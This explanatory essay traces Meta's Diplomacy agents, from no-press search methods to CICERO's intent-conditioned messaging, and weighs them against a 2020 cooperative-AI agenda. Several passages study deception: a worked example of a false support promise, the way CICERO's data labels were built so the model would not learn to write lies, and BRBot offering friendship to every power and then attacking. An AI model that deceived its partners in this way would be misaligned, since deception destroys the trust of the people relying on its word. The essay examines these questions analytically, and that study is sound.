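# CICERO, Meta's Diplomacy agent, as a test of progress in cooperative AI

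## Diplomacy and the cooperation problems posed in 2020

CICERO is an AI agent that Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and promises are not binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) reported that CICERO played the full game, including the conversation, at the level of strong human players.

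Two years earlier, in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) had asked AI researchers to spend less effort on games of pure rivalry and more on situations where agents could gain by working together but often fail to. Most of the group worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They wrote about how parties with partly opposed interests can talk usefully, when one should believe another, and what makes a promise hold. Diplomacy raises all of these problems, but a machine that plays it well may not have solved any of them. That depends on the details of the game as much as on the machine.

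### The rules

Allan Calhamer devised Diplomacy in 1954 and published it in 1959. The board is a map of Europe before the First World War, divided into 75 land and sea regions, and each player runs one of seven powers: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Thirty-four of the regions are supply centers. A power may keep as many armies and fleets as it has centers, so a power that takes a center from a neighbor can keep one more unit, and the neighbor one fewer. Russia starts with four centers and everyone else with three, which leaves twelve unowned. A player who holds 18 wins outright, but this is uncommon, and most games end in a draw or at an agreed date.

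The game involves no chance except in the draw for countries. Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023) gives players 30 minutes to negotiate before the first turn and 15 minutes before each later one. They can talk in private, spread rumours, eavesdrop, or put agreements in writing, but nothing they say or write is binding. Each player then secretly writes one order for each of their units. The players reveal their orders at the same time, and all the orders take effect together. Each game year has a spring turn and a fall turn, and centers change owner only after the fall turn.

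A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring region, or support another unit; a fleet can also carry an army across water. Only one unit may stand in a region, and all units are equally strong, so a lone attack on an occupied region ends in a standoff. But if a second unit gives up its own move to support the attack, it is two against one, and the defender has to retreat or leave the board. The supporting unit can belong to another player, but it must be able to reach the region under attack, and its order must name the exact move it supports.

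Diplomacy players negotiate because they start with only three or four units each and mostly stall if they act alone. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), a DeepMind paper on the version of the game without messages, makes a stronger claim, that the game's design ensures nobody can win without help, even though only one player can win.

### What a promise of support is worth

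In an invented position on a fall turn, a German army in Burgundy, next to Paris and Marseilles, has orders to hold. France has an army in Paris and a fleet in Marseilles, but the fleet cannot help in Burgundy because it is inland. Brest, a French supply center on the Atlantic coast, is empty. England has an army in Picardy that can reach either Burgundy or Brest.

France cannot dislodge the German army from Burgundy without help. England offers support, and has an honest reason to, since it also wants Germany pushed back. The French player must now decide whether the Paris army will attack Burgundy or cover Brest, and the English player must decide whether to give the support or move into Brest.

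| | England supports the attack | England moves to Brest |
|---|---|---|
| **France attacks Burgundy** | Two against one: the German army retreats, and Brest stays French | One against one: the attack fails, and England takes Brest |
| **France moves to Brest** | The support has no move to match, and Germany keeps Burgundy | Standoff at Brest, which stays French; Germany keeps Burgundy |

If France believes the promise, England can take Brest unopposed. England then gains a unit, France loses one, and the German army is still in Burgundy. The false promise matters because without it France might have moved the Paris army to Brest and blocked the English move. If France does not believe the promise, England still loses nothing by trying for Brest. So on this turn alone, and counting only centers, England never does worse by breaking its word and sometimes does better.

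A careful French player can work this out too, and will cover Brest. Germany then keeps Burgundy, because the two powers that could have driven it out together spent the turn guarding against each other. France needs a reason to think that England will do what it says, and better information about the board would not provide one.

A player's reason to keep a promise, when there is one, comes from the turns still ahead. England may need French help in the spring, and five other players are watching. Everyone hears the orders, but only the people in the conversation heard the promise, so when an English army enters Brest, the others must decide whether to believe France's account of what England had said. Deceit of this kind is ordinary play. Renegade Game Studios even illustrates a rule about blocked units with a Russian player who tells Germany that an army will leave Prussia, then orders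 it to stay.

### Zero-sum, constant-sum and mixed-motive games

In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to zero however the game ends. Chess is the standard example, with +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. In a constant-sum game, the payoffs add up to some other fixed number, such as 100 points for the players to divide. Subtracting an equal share of the 100 from every score makes the game zero-sum without changing anyone's reasons for any move.

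Diplomacy is a seven-player zero-sum game. A winner takes the whole score, a draw splits it, and the scoring rule in CICERO's games also divided a fixed total. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray et al., 2020) classes the game as zero-sum but also describes cooperation as almost essential to victory.

The players' points always total 100, but two players can still gain together because there are five others. Suppose France ends with *f* points and England with *e*. If they were the only players, *f* + *e* would equal 100, and every point one gained would be a point the other lost. With seven players, *f* + *e* equals 100 minus whatever the other five hold, which can change. France and England can both gain if Germany shrinks, or both lose if they quarrel while Germany grows. Each pair of players thus has some interests in common and some in conflict,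 which is what the term mixed-motive game means. Dafoe and colleagues argue more generally that adding a third player nearly always gives some pair a chance to cooperate, "if only against the third player".

The fixed total also limits what Diplomacy can show. The 2020 agenda opens with two extended examples, self-driving cars sharing a road and countries preparing for a pandemic, in which everyone could come out ahead. Diplomacy's seven players cannot all come out ahead, because whatever an alliance gains, somebody outside it loses. An alliance is therefore more like a price cartel than a shared vaccine reserve, and Dafoe and colleagues list this kind of exclusion among the possible harms of cooperative skill. Partners within an alliance still face the ordinary difficulties of communication and trust, however, which can be studied whatever one thinks of the alliance.

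### The agenda of December 2020

Dafoe and colleagues prepared their paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. They define a cooperation problem as one in which agents have opportunities to improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. The definition takes the agents' preferences as given. Whether a machine's preferences match its owner's is a separate problem, alignment, which they call "vertical" because one party has priority over the other. They study "horizontal" problems, in which several parties each have a claim to have their preferences count. This agenda does not require agents to be altruistic, so an agent that plays Diplomacy purely for its own score is a fair object of study.

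"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" criticises existing research for leaning towards two-player zero-sum games. Many of the field's best-known successes were in such games, including backgammon, chess, go, two-player poker and StarCraft. The paper treats this preference as understandable. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player has a strategy that guarantees a certain result against any opponent, and a computer can find it efficiently by linear programming. If there are several such strategies, it does not matter which one each side picks. The player does not need to consider the opponent's habits, beliefs or honesty. These guarantees no longer hold when there are more players or when interests overlap, because a good move then depends on what the others expect and intend.

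An agent cannot learn to cooperate in a game of purely conflicting interests, because the game offers no opportunity for it. Such games are also rare. If two players have two options each and simply rank the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. To see where research attention went, Dafoe and colleagues sorted multi-agent papers by keyword and counted citations. Machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers gave around 10 to 15 per cent of their multi-agent citations to work on purely conflicting interests, compared with 2 per cent for economics papers and 4 per cent for other multi-agent papers. They call the keyword method a rough proxy, but the gap is wide enough that a fair amount of misclassification would not eliminate it.

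"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" groups the skills that cooperation requires into four categories: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Each addresses a different way cooperation can fail, and small games illustrate the differences.

Understanding means predicting what others will do, or knowing the beliefs and preferences behind their actions. For example, two researchers may each be choosing a problem to work on. One cares only about working with the other, who strongly prefers a particular problem. If the first doesn't know about this preference, they may end up working separately, which is worse for both.

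Players who know each other's preferences perfectly may still need to communicate. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone does worse than one who hunts hare. It is stable for both to hunt stag or for both to hunt hare, so each has to guess what the other will do. An announcement of "stag" from one hunter can be enough to settle this, because if the other believes it, the first wants to follow through.

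In the Prisoner's Dilemma, understanding and communication are not enough to produce cooperation. In the version that Dafoe and colleagues use, two players who cooperate get 1 each and two who defect get 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the other gets −0.5. Each player therefore scores half a point more by defecting, whatever the other does, and talking does not change that. Cooperation becomes possible if one player can commit to cooperating if and only if the other does. The second player then gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it cooperates. The Burgundy example is similar, except that only England is tempted to defect.

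Institutions are the rules, norms and authorities that shape the game itself, from courts to the custom of driving on one side of the road. They can supply the other three capabilities when individuals cannot.

### Talk between parties who may deceive each other

Dafoe and colleagues write that when motives are mixed, the basic problem for communication is the incentive to deceive and the resulting risk of being deceived. If interests conflict completely, talk is useless, because each side should ignore any message the other wants it to hear. As interests become more aligned, even cheap talk (costless, nonbinding messages) generally becomes more effective. Diplomacy players' interests partly conflict and partly align, and the balance shifts from turn to turn.

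The agenda reviews several ways to make messages credible. One is the costly signal, an action that would be too burdensome for someone who was pretending. For example, an employer can learn something from a good grade in a hard course that a boast would not show. Designers can also build procedures, such as certain auctions, in which each participant does best by telling the truth. Cryptography can let people release information they own for one narrow purpose and keep the rest private. Societies may also settle on norms for machines, and Dafoe and colleagues suggest that these might require machines to declare that they are machines and to commit to avoiding deception.

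Most of this is missing from Diplomacy, where conversation is cheap talk in the strict sense. Players can still send costly signals on the board. A power with a spare center may decline to build the unit it is entitled to, usually for diplomatic reasons, according to Renegade Game Studios. If a player leaves a fleet unbuilt to calm a neighbour, the signal is costly because the player goes without that fleet.

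### Commitments and the devices that hold them

A commitment device penalizes breaking a promise or makes it impossible. Dafoe and colleagues call a device "soft" if it changes the incentives, as a penalty clause does, and "hard" if it removes options, as when an invading army burns its boats. They also distinguish unilateral devices, which one party can set up, from multilateral ones such as contracts, which need the consent of several parties. A commitment may be unconditional ("I will do this") or conditional ("I will do this if you do that"). Conditional commitments are more powerful, as the Prisoner's Dilemma shows, but much harder for one party to construct alone. Dafoe and colleagues suspect that most conditional commitments in use are multilateral.

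Diplomacy's rules prevent several familiar commitment devices from working. Players can sign a contract, but nobody enforces it. They cannot delegate the decision to a trusted third party, because the gamemaster, if there is one, is neutral and rules only on orders. They cannot commit by moving first, because everyone moves at once. The agenda also discusses trusted hardware and "smart contracts", programs that carry out an agreement automatically, but a standard game has neither.

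A player can arrange its units so that betrayal becomes difficult. If England pulled its army out of Picardy and back across the Channel, France could stop worrying about Brest that turn. This is a hard, unilateral commitment that every player can see, but it is clumsy because the same army can no longer help against Burgundy. A unit in position to help an ally is very often also in position to attack that ally.

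That leaves reputation, which Dafoe and colleagues describe as an asset that an agent puts up as collateral. Their Prisoner's Dilemma shows how it works. Suppose the two players meet repeatedly, each refuses to cooperate again with a partner who has defected, and a point in the next round is worth δ points now, where δ lies between 0 and 1. Steady cooperation is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). A defector gets 1.5 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 1/(1 − δ) is at least 1.5, which means δ must be at least one third.

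One can read δ as the chance that the partner will still matter next turn. In Diplomacy, this chance is high early on, when everyone is weak and needs allies, and falls as a player nears 18 centers or a fixed final year approaches. Dafoe and colleagues note that when players of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma know which round is last, know that the others know it, and so on through enough levels, reasoning backwards from the end leads them to defect from the start. People rarely reason that far, but experienced players still have grounds to trust an ally less in the last year than in the first.

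Formal reputation systems try to give people a reason to keep their word beyond a single relationship. On sites such as eBay, users rate each other after a deal so that strangers can learn who has kept a bargain. Diplomacy's rules include no such system. Within a game, players rely on their own memories and the complaints of whoever was betrayed. Across games, players can build reputations only if people know whom they are playing, which they don't in an anonymous game.

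### Why Diplomacy, and what would count as success

The 2020 agenda mentions no-press Diplomacy, which is played without messages, as a setting in which players communicate through their moves. Yoram Bachrach and Thore Graepel, who co-wrote the agenda, had also worked on *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*. In 2021 several of the agenda's co-writers published a comment in *Nature*, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". According to Brown and colleagues, the comment pointed out that perfectly matched interests are rare in life and gave Diplomacy as an example of an environment where agents have to cooperate even though their incentives partly conflict.

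Diplomacy fits the agenda's requirements for a training ground rather well. Dafoe and colleagues wanted tasks in which cooperative skill is crucial to success, hard to acquire, possible to learn, and measurable. Measurement is often the obstacle, but Diplomacy has an unusual advantage because every support and attack is recorded in machine-readable form. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015), a study of online Diplomacy, used those orders to tell which players were working together and which against each other. In full-press Diplomacy, the version with free private negotiation, researchers can also compare each order with what the player had promised.

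Dafoe and colleagues did not say what a Diplomacy agent would have to do to count as progress on their problems, so the three tests that follow are an interpretation of their agenda. Understanding has no test of its own because an agent needs it even to play without messages. Institutions have no test because the rulebook fixes them, and no player can appoint a judge.

The test for communication is whether the agent's messages change what others do, to mutual benefit. England's lie about Burgundy changes France's orders but leaves France worse off. An agent that wins by persuading other players may therefore still fail the test.

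The test of trust is whether others can tell when to believe the agent. A low rate of lying is not enough to pass. An agent fails if its partners believe everything it says, including what is false, or if it is honest but nobody listens to it. Its messages have to be informative about its coming orders, and the people it talks to have to be able to judge how informative they are. Changes of mind make this harder to measure. A player may sincerely promise support and drop the plan an hour later, which breaks a commitment without being a lie but harms the ally just as much.

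The test of commitment is whether the agent can bind itself or give others reason to rely on its promises. The standard game has no binding contracts, so an agent has to pass mainly by giving others reason to rely on it. Its record on turns when it had nothing to gain by breaking a promise is weak evidence of this. Better evidence comes from turns like the fall turn at Brest, when an adjacent supply center is undefended and an ally has trusted the agent's word.

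## 2019 to 2022: learning to play Diplomacy without talking

Researchers have written Diplomacy programs since the 1980s, but until 2019 the good ones followed hand-written rules and played far worse than people, even in "no-press" games, where players can't exchange messages. By October 2022 Meta had a no-press agent that ranked first in a tournament with 62 human players. The research from these years gave Meta CICERO's planning method and the main reason for building it around records of human play.

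Players in a no-press game still communicate a little. A player who supports a neighbor's army unasked is proposing an alliance, and on some sites even an impossible order can serve as a hint. An agent therefore has to guess what other people intend and act in ways they can understand. It also has to choose among a huge number of moves. A unit has 26 valid orders on average and a player may control up to 17 units, so a program usually cannot list all its options, let alone everyone else's.

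### Imitating people, then improving on them

Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, collected 156,468 games that people had played online and trained a neural network, DipNet, to imitate them. Most of the games included negotiation, but the dataset left out the messages. DipNet takes the board and the previous orders as input and assigns a probability to each possible order for each unit. A rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation is called a policy. On games kept out of the training data, DipNet's top choice matched the human order for 61.3 per cent of units when it was given the person's orders for the preceding units. It reproduced a player's whole set of orders 23.5 per cent of the time. DipNet easily beat the rule-based programs, and one DipNet playing against six copies of a simple program called GreedyBot won 97.8 per cent of its games.

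Paquette and colleagues then trained DipNet further by self-play, in which an agent plays against copies of itself and learns to repeat whatever earns reward. This did not clearly make DipNet stronger, and it made it worse at cooperating. The self-play version's support for other powers was effective 5.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10.2 per cent for the version trained only by imitation.

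DeepMind's researchers had more success with reinforcement learning in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*. Their agent samples candidate actions, samples what the other six players might do, and picks the candidate with the best average outcome as estimated by a second network. A new policy network learns to copy these choices, and the cycle repeats. In the FPPI-2 variant, the agent responds to a mixture of all its earlier versions, so that it does not learn to beat only the latest one.

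A win counted as 1 point, and survivors shared the point equally if time ran out, so seven equally good players would each average a seventh, or 14.3 per cent. One FPPI-2 agent among six DipNets scored 19.4 per cent, and one DipNet among six FPPI-2 agents scored 0.8 per cent. Another variant, FPPI-1, was clearly weaker than FPPI-2 when the two met, but it did better against the DipNets, scoring 26.4 per cent. The DipNets imitated human players, but DeepMind did not test any of these agents against people.

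Facebook, as Meta was then called, did so with SearchBot, the agent described in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*. SearchBot also starts from an imitation policy, trained only on the moves of above-average players, but it runs a new search on every turn. It lists the most likely actions for each of the seven players and then simulates the turn hundreds or thousands of times. After each simulation, it calculates how much more each action would have scored than the player's current policy did. This difference is the action's regret, and SearchBot shifts probability towards the actions with the most accumulated regret. This procedure, called regret matching, looks for an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. SearchBot evaluates each simulated turn by assuming that every player will follow the imitation policy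 afterwards.

In 116 anonymous games on the site webdiplomacy.net, SearchBot scored 26.6 per cent, give or take 3.2 (one standard error, as for the other margins below), and ranked 17th of 901 players. The two top finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention also looked for weaknesses in it, in games with one human and six copies of the same bot. They scored 39.1 per cent against DipNets and 5.7 per cent against SearchBots, over 35 games each. Facebook's researchers took this as evidence that SearchBot was hard to exploit. The evidence may be weaker than it looks, because later experiments showed that a capable player can do badly against six identical agents simply by playing differently from them.

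### Self-play without human games

SearchBot learned from human games which moves to consider and how to judge a position. In chess and Go, programs had become stronger than any person without learning from human games. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues tried to do the same in Diplomacy with an agent called DORA (*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, 2021).

DORA begins with two untrained networks, one to propose actions and one to estimate the value of positions. At each position in a self-play game it computes an approximate equilibrium among the proposed actions and usually plays it. Training then moves the value network towards the equilibrium's value and the proposal network towards its actions. DORA would never learn a good action that the network never proposes, so it also changes the orders of a few neighboring units in promising actions and adds the altered versions that do better to the proposals.

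Bakhtin and colleagues first used a two-player variant, France against Austria, with the same map and target of 18 centers. Five leading players of this variant, including the top-ranked one on webdiplomacy.net, played 26 games against DORA after as much practice as they wanted. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria and averaged a score of 73 per cent in its 13 games as France, the harder side. Its overall score was 87 per cent, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck in its own random choices.

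They then trained DORA on the seven-player game and tested it by placing one copy of an agent among six copies of another. They also built an agent that started from networks trained on human games and improved through self-play. Scores follow the sum-of-squares rule, which gives each player in a draw the square of their center count divided by the sum of all players' squared counts.

| One copy of | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-started agents |
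|---|---|---|---|
| **SearchBot** | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| **DORA** | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| **Human-started agent** | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

A single DORA playing six SearchBots scored less than an equal share of 14.3 per cent, and a single SearchBot playing six DORAs scored far less, so neither agent was simply stronger than the other. DORA and the human-started agent also both did very badly when outnumbered by the other. The best evidence on why came from a second DORA, trained by the same method with a different random seed. A single copy of one DORA scored 7.5 per cent against six of the other, and the reverse match gave 3.2 per cent. Each had learned to play well with its own copies, in a way that did not carry over even to an agent trained by the same method.

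In the 2022 tournament, a retrained version of DORA played 50 games, each against six people, and scored 13 per cent, give or take 3. This was about the average score, but it put DORA 32nd of the 43 participants who had played at least five games. Three expert players reviewed some of the games without knowing which agent was which. One complained that DORA, as France, attacked Italy when Italy was its only ally, and thought that it misjudged what people were likely to do and made no allowance for vindictiveness.

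Weakness may explain some of this. Seven-player games take four to five times as long as two-player ones and each equilibrium takes more computation, so in 2021 the researchers used a smaller network for the full game. But weakness would not explain why two equally trained DORAs cannot play with each other.

### Why the guarantee stops at two players

If self-play in a two-player zero-sum game reaches an equilibrium, the first player has a policy x, the second has a policy y, and the first player has an expected score v. By definition, the second player cannot gain by switching from y to another policy. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, no switch can push the first player's expected score below v. So x scores at least v on average against any opponent, including people who play nothing like y. In a balanced game v is an even result, so x does not lose on average.

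Self-play can find such a policy. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin and colleagues prove that an exact version of their method converges to an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game of this type, provided it considers every legal action and keeps revisiting every position. DORA only approximates this method, and its two-player version fell short of an equilibrium. An agent trained specifically to beat it won 90.5 per cent of the time.

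Once there are allies, the argument fails at its second step. Suppose two players can take either Munich or Burgundy from a third, but only if both choose the same target. They get 1 each if they match and 0 if they don't. Both choosing Munich is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing Burgundy. Copies of one agent may settle on Munich in self-play and score 1 every time, but a copy paired with a person who always chooses Burgundy scores 0. The person's choice hurts both allies and benefits the third player, which cannot happen when there are only two sides. More self-play would not help, because the agent already gets the maximum score there.

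Diplomacy is full of choices like this because support has to match the supported move exactly. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that incompatible equilibria arise this way. Having more than two players does not by itself make self-play fail. Self-play has produced superhuman play in six-player poker, where the rules forbid collusion and most players fold early, often leaving only two.

Starting from human play helped, as the table shows, but the benefit faded as training continued. The human-started agent scored 36.3 per cent among SearchBots after 50,000 training updates and 28.4 per cent after 300,000. It did best when the researchers stopped training early and kept its proposal network fixed during the training games. Self-play made the agent stronger while also moving it away from human conventions.

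### piKL: a price on departing from human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, put the human policy into the planning itself, with a penalty for leaving it. Their algorithm is called piKL. Write τ(a) for the probability that the imitation network gives to action a. This is the anchor policy. Write π(a) for the probability under the policy that the planner is looking for. The planner maximizes

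utility(π) = expected value of π − λ · KL(π‖τ)

where KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)), summed over all the actions. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts weight on actions that people rarely choose. The number λ is the price of each unit of divergence. At λ = 0 the planner cares only about winning, and at a very large λ it copies the anchor.

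Hold the other players' behavior fixed for a moment, and let Q(a) be the expected value of action a. The planner then has to maximize

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a))

with the probabilities adding up to 1. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another cannot raise the total, so the derivative with respect to π(a) must be the same for every action. That derivative is Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) − λ. It follows that log(π(a)/τ(a)) equals Q(a)/λ plus a constant, and therefore

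π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

The planner starts from the probability that a human would choose each action and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the action's value. An action that starts at zero therefore stays at zero, however good it is.

Suppose people choose a familiar move 90 per cent of the time and an unfamiliar one 10 per cent, and the planner assigns a value of 0.2 to the familiar move and 0.5 to the unfamiliar one.

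With λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.9 × e² ≈ 6.65 and 0.1 × e⁵ ≈ 14.84. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.31 and 0.69, so the planner usually chooses the better move. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.9 × e^0.2 ≈ 1.10 and 0.1 × e^0.5 ≈ 0.16, which give probabilities of about 0.87 and 0.13, close to the human probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The two moves are equally likely at λ ≈ 0.14.

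The planner mixes the two moves because mixing gives the highest utility after the penalty for diverging from human play. At λ = 0.1, always playing the unfamiliar move is worth 0.5, but the divergence is log 10 ≈ 2.3, so the penalty is 0.23 and the total is 0.27. Copying people is worth 0.23 and has no penalty. Playing the familiar move with probability 0.31 and the unfamiliar one with probability 0.69 is worth about 0.31 after the penalty.

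In a real game the other players' behavior is not fixed, because they are planning too. The algorithm therefore plans for all seven players over many iterations. On each one, every simulated player draws an action from its current policy and notes what each of its own actions would have earned against the others' draws. Q(a) is the average of those earnings so far. The next policy is

π(a) ∝ exp{(Q(a) + λ log τ(a)) / (κ + λ)}

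where κ is a "temperature" that keeps early policies from committing too soon. As κ shrinks towards zero over the iterations, this becomes the formula above.

Jacob and colleagues have the agent play the average of its policies over all iterations, rather than the last one. Methods like this can cycle from one iteration to the next, as rock-paper-scissors players do when each counters the other's last throw, and the standard convergence results apply to the average. For piKL, they prove that in a game with any number of players, the average policy's divergence from the anchor ends up no greater than a constant divided by λ. They also prove that in two-player zero-sum games the average policy comes close to an equilibrium, and that it comes closer when λ is smaller. No such equilibrium result covers seven-player Diplomacy, so the case for piKL there rests on experiments.

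Jacob and colleagues measured how accurately each planner predicted orders in 226 human games and how well it scored against six copies of the imitation policy. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, which pulls the planner only mildly towards human play, it beat planning without a penalty by about 5 per cent in score and 6 per cent in accuracy. DORA's policy predicted only 29.1 per cent of human orders.

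### Planning for several kinds of people

With a single λ, every simulated player is equally attached to the familiar move. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the single λ with a probability distribution over several values. On each iteration, every simulated player draws a λ and acts on the policy for that value. One can think of the values as types of player, from those who mostly follow habit to those who calculate. In the example above, if a neighbor is equally likely to have λ = 0.1 or λ = 1, the planner gives the familiar move a probability of (0.31 + 0.87)/2, or about 0.59.

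The agent can play differently from the people it models. Bakhtin and colleagues gave the simulated players four equally likely values of λ, from 0.0001 to 0.1. The agent itself played with λ = 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it kept closer to human openings. This let it predict human habits in others but depart from them freely when that was to its advantage. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning (2022)* also uses a distribution over λ, to model people of different skill.

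The 2022 agent, Diplodocus, also trained by self-play. Bakhtin and colleagues kept most of DORA's training procedure but replaced its equilibrium search with the new version of piKL, using the same human anchor throughout. As a result, the value network learned to estimate what a position was worth among strong players who still played recognizably like humans, whereas DORA's network had estimated what it was worth if seven DORAs played on from it. As training progressed, Diplodocus scored higher in tests and still predicted human moves accurately, while the unanchored agents drifted away from human play.

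### Two hundred games with people

Meta tested two versions of Diplodocus, trained with different values of λ, along with DORA and BRBot, which was trained to find the best reply to opponents who always follow the imitation policy. Each agent played 50 games, each time against six people. The people knew that one of the seven players was an AI but not which. They were paid by the hour, so they had no financial reason to collude, and the final year was random, so nobody could plan a betrayal for a known last turn.

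The two versions of Diplodocus scored 27 and 26 per cent, each plus or minus 4 points, and ranked first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games. A person who scored 25 per cent came second, and BRBot came sixth with 23 per cent. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) claim only that Diplodocus played at least at expert level for this group. They caution that with margins this wide, the tournament does not show Diplodocus to be better than the best people, or even clearly better than BRBot. The contractor who ran the games also ended many of the first 80 or so too early.

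The gap between DORA and the other three agents is easier to interpret. All four could search and had the same type of network. Only DORA had learned nothing from people, and it scored about half as much as Diplodocus. Given BRBot's result, it is less certain from the human games alone whether piKL's particular way of using human data matters. In a larger test against other programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29 per cent, and BRBot scored 18 per cent.

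Before any language was involved, researchers had good evidence that an agent that needs allies must learn how they behave and cannot work this out from the rules. This is progress on what the 2020 agenda calls understanding, but it is weaker evidence about trust. Each of the three expert reviewers named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which version and how cooperative each was. One expert rated the first-placed version's ability to cooperate as low and thought its style "will not hold up in press games", while another rated its ability as very strong. The first expert found the other version good at signaling but inclined to reconsider its alliances every turn, sometimes before it had benefited from them. BRBot offered friendship to every power at once, so its offers conveyed no useful information, and it still attacked when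 it saw an opening.

Conversation makes the problem of conventions much harder. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that agents trained from scratch would almost certainly not end up using English if they could send each other messages. CICERO's designers kept the human anchor and made it depend on the conversation as well as the board.

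## 2022: how CICERO turned plans into messages

CICERO has a planner that chooses moves and a language model that writes messages. The planner gives the language model a short list of orders, some for CICERO's own units and some for the units of the player it is writing to. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues call this list an intent in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. The language model then writes what a human player with that plan might write. It does not have to work out a strategy, or even which moves are legal.

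Meta's description of CICERO as largely honest also depends on the intent. For CICERO's own units, the intent always lists the orders CICERO currently plans to give this turn, so a message that follows them is true when CICERO sends it.

### One turn against England

In an example from the same article, CICERO plays France and is fighting England, though both powers would gain by stopping. CICERO has just offered a truce that would free England to deal with Russia and France to deal with Italy. England has a fleet in the English Channel. CICERO has a fleet nearby and armies in Kiel and Holland.

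Suppose England agrees to leave the Channel if CICERO's fleet goes back to the North Atlantic. A network trained on human games uses the board and the conversation to estimate how likely each player is to give each set of orders. The planner then shifts these estimates towards moves that would benefit the player making them. The resulting prediction is an 85 per cent probability that England will withdraw to the North Sea. CICERO plans to withdraw its own fleet as agreed and to start moving its armies away from the coast.

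If England replies instead that it can't trust CICERO, the planner estimates a roughly 90 per cent chance that England will attack. CICERO's fleet then attacks Edinburgh, and its armies stay on the coast to defend. England might also accept the truce on condition that CICERO moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. The planner rejects that condition because it would leave CICERO too vulnerable, so CICERO withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies where they can defend.

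Once CICERO has a plan, the language model writes several candidate messages, a set of filters discards the bad ones, and CICERO sends one of the rest. It plans again after every message it sends or receives. When negotiation time runs out, CICERO submits the orders from its latest plan, even if it had planned different ones earlier.

### Labeling old messages with plans

Meta obtained 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net, including 40,408 in which players exchanged a total of 12.9 million messages. The team started with R2C2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters pretrained on internet text, and trained it to predict each message in these games. The model's input included the board, recent orders, the sender's conversations with all six other players, and the sender's skill on a scale from 1 to 5. In play, CICERO always sets the skill to 5 so that the model imitates roughly the best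 fifth of players.

This training alone would produce plausible messages with no way to steer them. To make the model follow a plan, the team had to train it on millions of messages, each paired with the plan behind it, but nobody had recorded the players' plans.

The orders that players gave at the end of the turn make poor substitute labels because they may not match what the players wrote. In the Burgundy example, England promises to support the French attack and then moves into Brest. If the label for England's message is "move to Brest", the model learns that a player who plans to take Brest writes to France offering support in Burgundy. When CICERO later planned a similar attack, the model would write the same lie. Labels can also fail to match honest messages, since a player may sincerely promise support and then change plans after hearing from somebody else. With enough mismatched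 labels, the model could learn to ignore the plan altogether.

Bakhtin and colleagues therefore defined a message's intent as the orders that its sender and recipient would most likely give if no more messages followed. They trained a second network, the intent model, to predict orders from conversations, and ran it on every message in the dataset. According to the article's supplement, by Brown and colleagues, the intent model received for each message the conversation only up to that point, followed by two invented messages in which both players confirmed that they had entered their orders. These made the model treat whatever the players had just discussed as settled.

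The intent model would still have learned from liars, so the team removed the turns on which somebody had probably lied. They had no examples of lies marked as such. Instead, they took a language model already trained on Diplomacy conversations and calculated how likely it was that a player would begin the next turn with a message like "you lied to me last turn". Each turn's lie score was

lie score = max over pairs (i, j) of Σ P(i sends m to j | this turn's conversation, next turn's position)

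where the sum runs over a set of such complaints. The team discarded the 5 per cent of turns with the highest scores.

The detector identifies messages that are expected to draw complaints, and a player who sincerely changed plans and hurt an ally may get the same complaint as a liar. The team chose the 5 per cent cut-off, so it is not an estimate of how often people lie in Diplomacy. Brown and colleagues report accuracy only for the labels the detector helped to produce, not for the detector itself.

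The lies stayed in the language model's training data, but with different labels. A false offer to support an attack on Burgundy would now usually carry the label "support the attack on Burgundy", matching what the message meant. The model could therefore learn from these messages how people talk about support without learning to offer it when the plan was something else.

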